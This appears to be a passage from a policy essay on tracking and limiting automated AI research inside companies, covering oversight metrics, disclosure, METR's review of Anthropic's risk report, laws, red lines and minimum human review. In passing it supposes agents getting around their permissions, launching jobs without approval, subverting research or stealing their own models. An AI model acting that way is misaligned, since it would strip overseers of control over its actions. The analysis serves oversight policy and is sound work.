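| Blind re-review of a random sample | The second reader finds many serious errors that earlier checks missed | A skilled second reader finds few | The second reader is a copy of the model that wrote the work |
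| Human review time by type of work | It falls as much for training data and safety tests as for routine code | It falls for routine code and holds steady for the riskiest changes | The company publishes only an average |
| Interventions | They fall, and full logs contain serious errors that nobody corrected | They fall, and full logs contain few such errors | They fall, and nobody reads the logs |
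| Bug fixes | More of them repair recent AI-written code, even relative to its volume | Most of the extra ones repair old faults | They increase, and nobody records what caused the faults |
| Staff understanding | People can't explain recent work without AI help | People can explain it and find faults in it | People say in a survey that they understand it |
| A change of model | Defects rise, and the company keeps review at its reduced level | The company restores review until it has tested the new model | The company relies on the old model's record |

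## Reporting the measures and setting limits by them

Nearly all the evidence that could show whether a drop in human review was justified or a loss of oversight is inside AI companies. Suppose that people at one company approved all ten changes to its training pipeline in spring, but only five of ten in summer, and the other five went ahead without human approval. If the company publishes both figures, anyone can ask what changed, and its own staff can object if the figures don't match what they see at work. But outsiders can't check whether there were really ten changes. An auditor with access to the codebase could count them and question the people who approved the five to see whether they understood what they were approving. A government could compare the company with its competitors and, if a law gave it the power, order the company to go back to having people approve every such change.

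*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the public trusts Walmart's reported income because auditors check it, and that a law requiring disclosure without auditing would create little trust. The article says nobody has a comparable way to verify whether AI companies follow their own safety plans.

### Which measures to start with

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with the oversight measures that are easiest to collect. They also rate how sensitive each measure is and suggest which ones governments could collect confidentially.

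| Measure | Effort for the company | Sensitivity | Suggested for confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Among the easiest | High | Yes |
| How researchers spend their time | Among the easiest | Low to moderate | No |
| Permission lists | Among the easiest | Moderate to high | No |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Somewhat more | Moderate to high | Yes |
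| Defects by level of review | The most | Moderate to high | No |

The confidential list also includes how a company divides its computing power among activities and what share of its research spending goes to computing. These measures show how far automation has gone, but they could also reveal the company's priorities to competitors.

The most surprising omission from the confidential list is the defect measure, the only one that tracks the oversight gap directly. A company is unlikely to publish figures that make its reviewers look bad, so a confidential report seems the natural place for them. The measure may have been left out because the data takes effort to collect, but a government could start with a small random sample of changes to training data.

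Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could receive some figures as industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets but could hide the company that most needs attention. Suppose five companies make the same number of changes to training data. If four of them approve 95% of their changes in advance and the fifth approves 20%, the industry average is 80%. It would be better for a government to receive each company's figure and publish only the total.

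Companies may also be able to publish more than they think. Chan and colleagues consider the distribution of computing power highly sensitive, yet Anthropic has published part of its own. Raj reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety work, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power. Still, these figures show that a company can publish a share without revealing the total.

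### Figures that arrive too late

Many of these measures are *lagging indicators*, meaning they record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that there may be much less opportunity to respond by the time the figures look worrying. Anthropic's automation index rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. At that pace, the share of work that Claude leads could rise by about 50 points between two annual audits.

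The most important change may also barely affect the figures. If agents do everything except choose the research direction, automating that choice could greatly accelerate progress while changing a company's index by only a point or two.

Scores on tests of research ability could give earlier warning, but Chan and colleagues think it is hard to predict real automation from them. A list of what agents are permitted to do might give better warning of changes in oversight, because a company has to grant a permission before its agents can legitimately use it. If a company reported each new permission to change training data or start large jobs before it took effect, an auditor could ask about it before an agent first launched a job without approval. This wouldn't help with agents that get around their permissions.

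### What Anthropic and OpenAI have undertaken

Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly for governments, outside researchers and the public, according to Mint. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that the company has urged other leading developers to publish similar measures. Anthropic believes any of them could reproduce the index with their own data and outside validation, according to Engadget. But two companies' results might not be comparable, even if they follow the same method, if one records more of its decisions or uses a stricter model to grade the work.

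Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed outside evaluators, who would have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees. With this access, the evaluators could answer questions that published percentages can't, such as whether a person who approved a plan had read it. How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluators can publish findings that the company dislikes.

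In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. It promised to remain transparent even without this requirement, within the limits of security and trade secrets.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 proposal for US federal law, would have companies publish reports on how they track self-improvement. An independent auditor would check every year whether companies follow their safety frameworks. Companies would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, and assessors certified by CAISI would check these measurements periodically. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, so the measurements would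 inform policy but would not automatically trigger any action.

A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the proposal lists duties that have to be met in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards self-improvement, so assessors can't check a company's measurements against a standard until someone has written one.

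Since the start of October, METR has assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, Anthropic has promised its own report, and OpenAI has updated its figures on its agents' success. Neither company appears to have added a figure for how much people review.

### What METR could check

An earlier review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), shows what outside access can achieve. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to the review, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model did so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities.

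The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen that answer, although only the first would think the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, and reported that none of the participants thought the model met it. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Only the other 15 had put the chance below 50%. The public could have learned from Anthropic's other documents that five people had first answered differently, but not that one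 answer was missing.

METR also saw the wording of the survey, an internal review of the report and some results of the company's monitoring for faster progress. It received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their answers, but it couldn't verify that Anthropic hadn't, and Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

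METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. That second kind of evidence doesn't exist for a model used only inside a company, so an outside reviewer would depend much more on the company's own records.

METR also objected to the argument itself, because Anthropic had tried to show only that the model couldn't *fully* automate research. A limit that applies only to full automation wouldn't cover AI systems that did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people set the direction. Progress could still accelerate enormously in that case, with many of the same dangers.

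The review took about two months, from early March to METR's publication on 8 May. It covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which already existed by then. Anthropic could veto publication. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions only. Such a veto still weakens the evidence from these reviews, because readers can't know about a review that a company kept from being published.

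Outside review of this kind isn't yet routine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from agents inside their companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review, but it hadn't done so when the commentator thezvi (2026) discussed the company's August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

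### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to AI used inside a company as well as to released products. Chan and colleagues report that the act requires a large developer to explain how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

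The law requires companies to describe their approach, but the quoted text doesn't require a figure for autonomy or human review. Laboratories A and B could both truthfully write that a person approves important changes. OpenAI, for example, uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out its procedures for managing severe risks, to meet both the Californian requirement and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

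Other laws also seem not to require a measure of autonomy or human review. OpenAI describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as sharing the core elements of California's law, and its account of those elements doesn't mention such a requirement. According to Chan and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires some companies to disclose information about the computing power used in training, but this shows the size of a training run, not who supervised it.

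It's therefore likely that no law yet requires a company to report how independently its agents work or how much people review. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that information on the automation of AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. In September 2026, OpenAI still wrote of mandatory tracking as something to be introduced. In a policy statement that builds on its June proposal, OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules with shared measures of self-improvement. The prospects for such rules are unclear, since Ghaffary reports that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules in September.

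### The red line and a month-long plan

Some proposals would limit automated research as well as require companies to report it. The best-known is a red line that an international group of scientists suggested in 2024. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) restate it in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* as a rule that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without "explicit human approval and assistance". They add that it is still unclear what would make approval meaningful.

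Suppose the duplicates researcher approves a two-page plan that lets agents spend a month improving the training data for the next model. The agents run 3,000 experiments and merge 200 changes, 20 of which alter the training data. Nobody looks at the work until day 30.

The approval was explicit. If one approval can cover a whole plan, the month of work satisfies that half of the red line, and a year of work would too. If every improvement needs its own approval, the researcher has to make up to 200 decisions, and she may stop reading well before the end. The requirement for human *assistance* is harder to meet, since nobody helped the agents after the first day. But someone could argue that writing the plan was assistance, or that restarting a crashed machine would be.

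A workable version of the red line would apply when the agents' work enters the next model, because that is when one AI system improves another. Before then, someone who can explain the 20 data changes without AI help would have to approve them. The month-long plan would not meet this requirement unless somebody studied the changes after day 30. The agents could still experiment freely until then, provided their experiments were isolated.

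Clymer and colleagues also restate the red line as a limit on what AI systems are *allowed* to do, which is weaker than a limit on what they are *able* to do. A written rule is enough to forbid agents from starting a training run, but preventing them from starting one requires technical controls that work even if an agent tries to get around them.

### Thresholds for automated research

Clymer and colleagues held a workshop with 20 participants and proposed two thresholds of their own. A company crosses the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would.

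No company is likely to run that experiment, but staff estimates allow a rough calculation. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's research staff was that AI made them about four times as productive. If that is right, losing the agents would cut their output by 75%, while losing half the staff would cut it by about 50%, or less if computing power limits research. By this estimate, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the company would be at the threshold. METR's doubts about staff surveys apply here too, so the result is suggestive at best.

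By the time a company reaches this point, Clymer and colleagues want its staff to thoroughly understand how its models are trained, tested and made safe, and want it to have tools that detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power. The month-long plan might meet the requirement on computing power, because the agents stayed within their budget. But it would fail the requirement on understanding if nobody could explain the 20 data changes, no matter how many approvals the company had on file. Requiring people to understand the work is therefore more useful than requiring them to approve it, as the red line does.

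The second threshold concerns agents that could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By the time agents cross it, companies should be ready to tell their governments rapidly about new dangers and to protect their models from theft, including by the models themselves. The plan's one approval a month might count as very little human assistance, but that alone doesn't cross the threshold, which also depends on what the agents can achieve. Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds, which are not binding, as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

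Companies' own thresholds mostly concern speed or capability. Anthropic's policy, as Chan and colleagues describe it, refers to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. METR found that development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a similar multiple but measured against a different baseline.

OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement requires progress to be five times as fast for several months. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold applied, and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has crossed it. The post proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months instead. An outside organization would then do the measuring, but two months is more than 300 working hours,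 about twenty times the length at which METR's measurements became unreliable. A company could also stop reviewing its agents' work without crossing any of these thresholds, as long as its research went no faster.

### Minimum levels of human involvement

Chan and colleagues mention a more direct option, which is for governments to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. They don't propose a number, and the month-long plan shows how hard it would be to choose what to count.

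| Possible minimum | How the plan could meet it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every plan | One approval on day 1 | The agents interpret the plan in a way nobody expected |
| People review 10% of changes | Someone reads the 20 easiest of the 200 | Nobody reads the changes to the training data |
| One hour of review per 100 agent-hours | 100 hours of reading after day 30 | An error on day 2 spoils four weeks of experiments |
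| A person checks the logs every day | Only by adding about 30 checks | The person skims the logs |
| A person approves every change to training data | Only by adding 20 approvals | The person approves them without understanding them |

The last two would add most to the plan because they specify when people must check work or what they must check. But the company could meet both without much thought, so an auditor would need to plant errors and see whether anyone catches them. If people catch nearly all the planted errors in a type of work and random audits find few real ones, it would be reasonable to let the company check that work less often. Otherwise, a fixed minimum would force staff to keep reading work that no longer needs it.

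Setting a limit on a measure also changes what companies want to report. At present, a company that sells coding agents benefits from reporting that they do a lot of its work, but Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation if they feared government intervention. If a law capped the share of work graded AL4, staff could send each agent a few unnecessary corrections and grade the task AL3. Independent data collection would make this harder, and limits on specific actions are harder to manipulate in this way than limits on a subjective grade.

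Even a limit that companies obey may only move the risk elsewhere. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, by the US think tank IFP, proposes thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that exceeded one would have an incentive to shift resources to other work, such as making existing AI more widely available.

OpenAI's experience suggests that it matters where a company redirects the computing power that a restriction frees. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. With no incentive to use it for something else, the company increased reinforcement learning on other models enough to offset about 85% of the decline. The restriction could still have reduced the risk, because the restricted model may well have been the most dangerous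 one.
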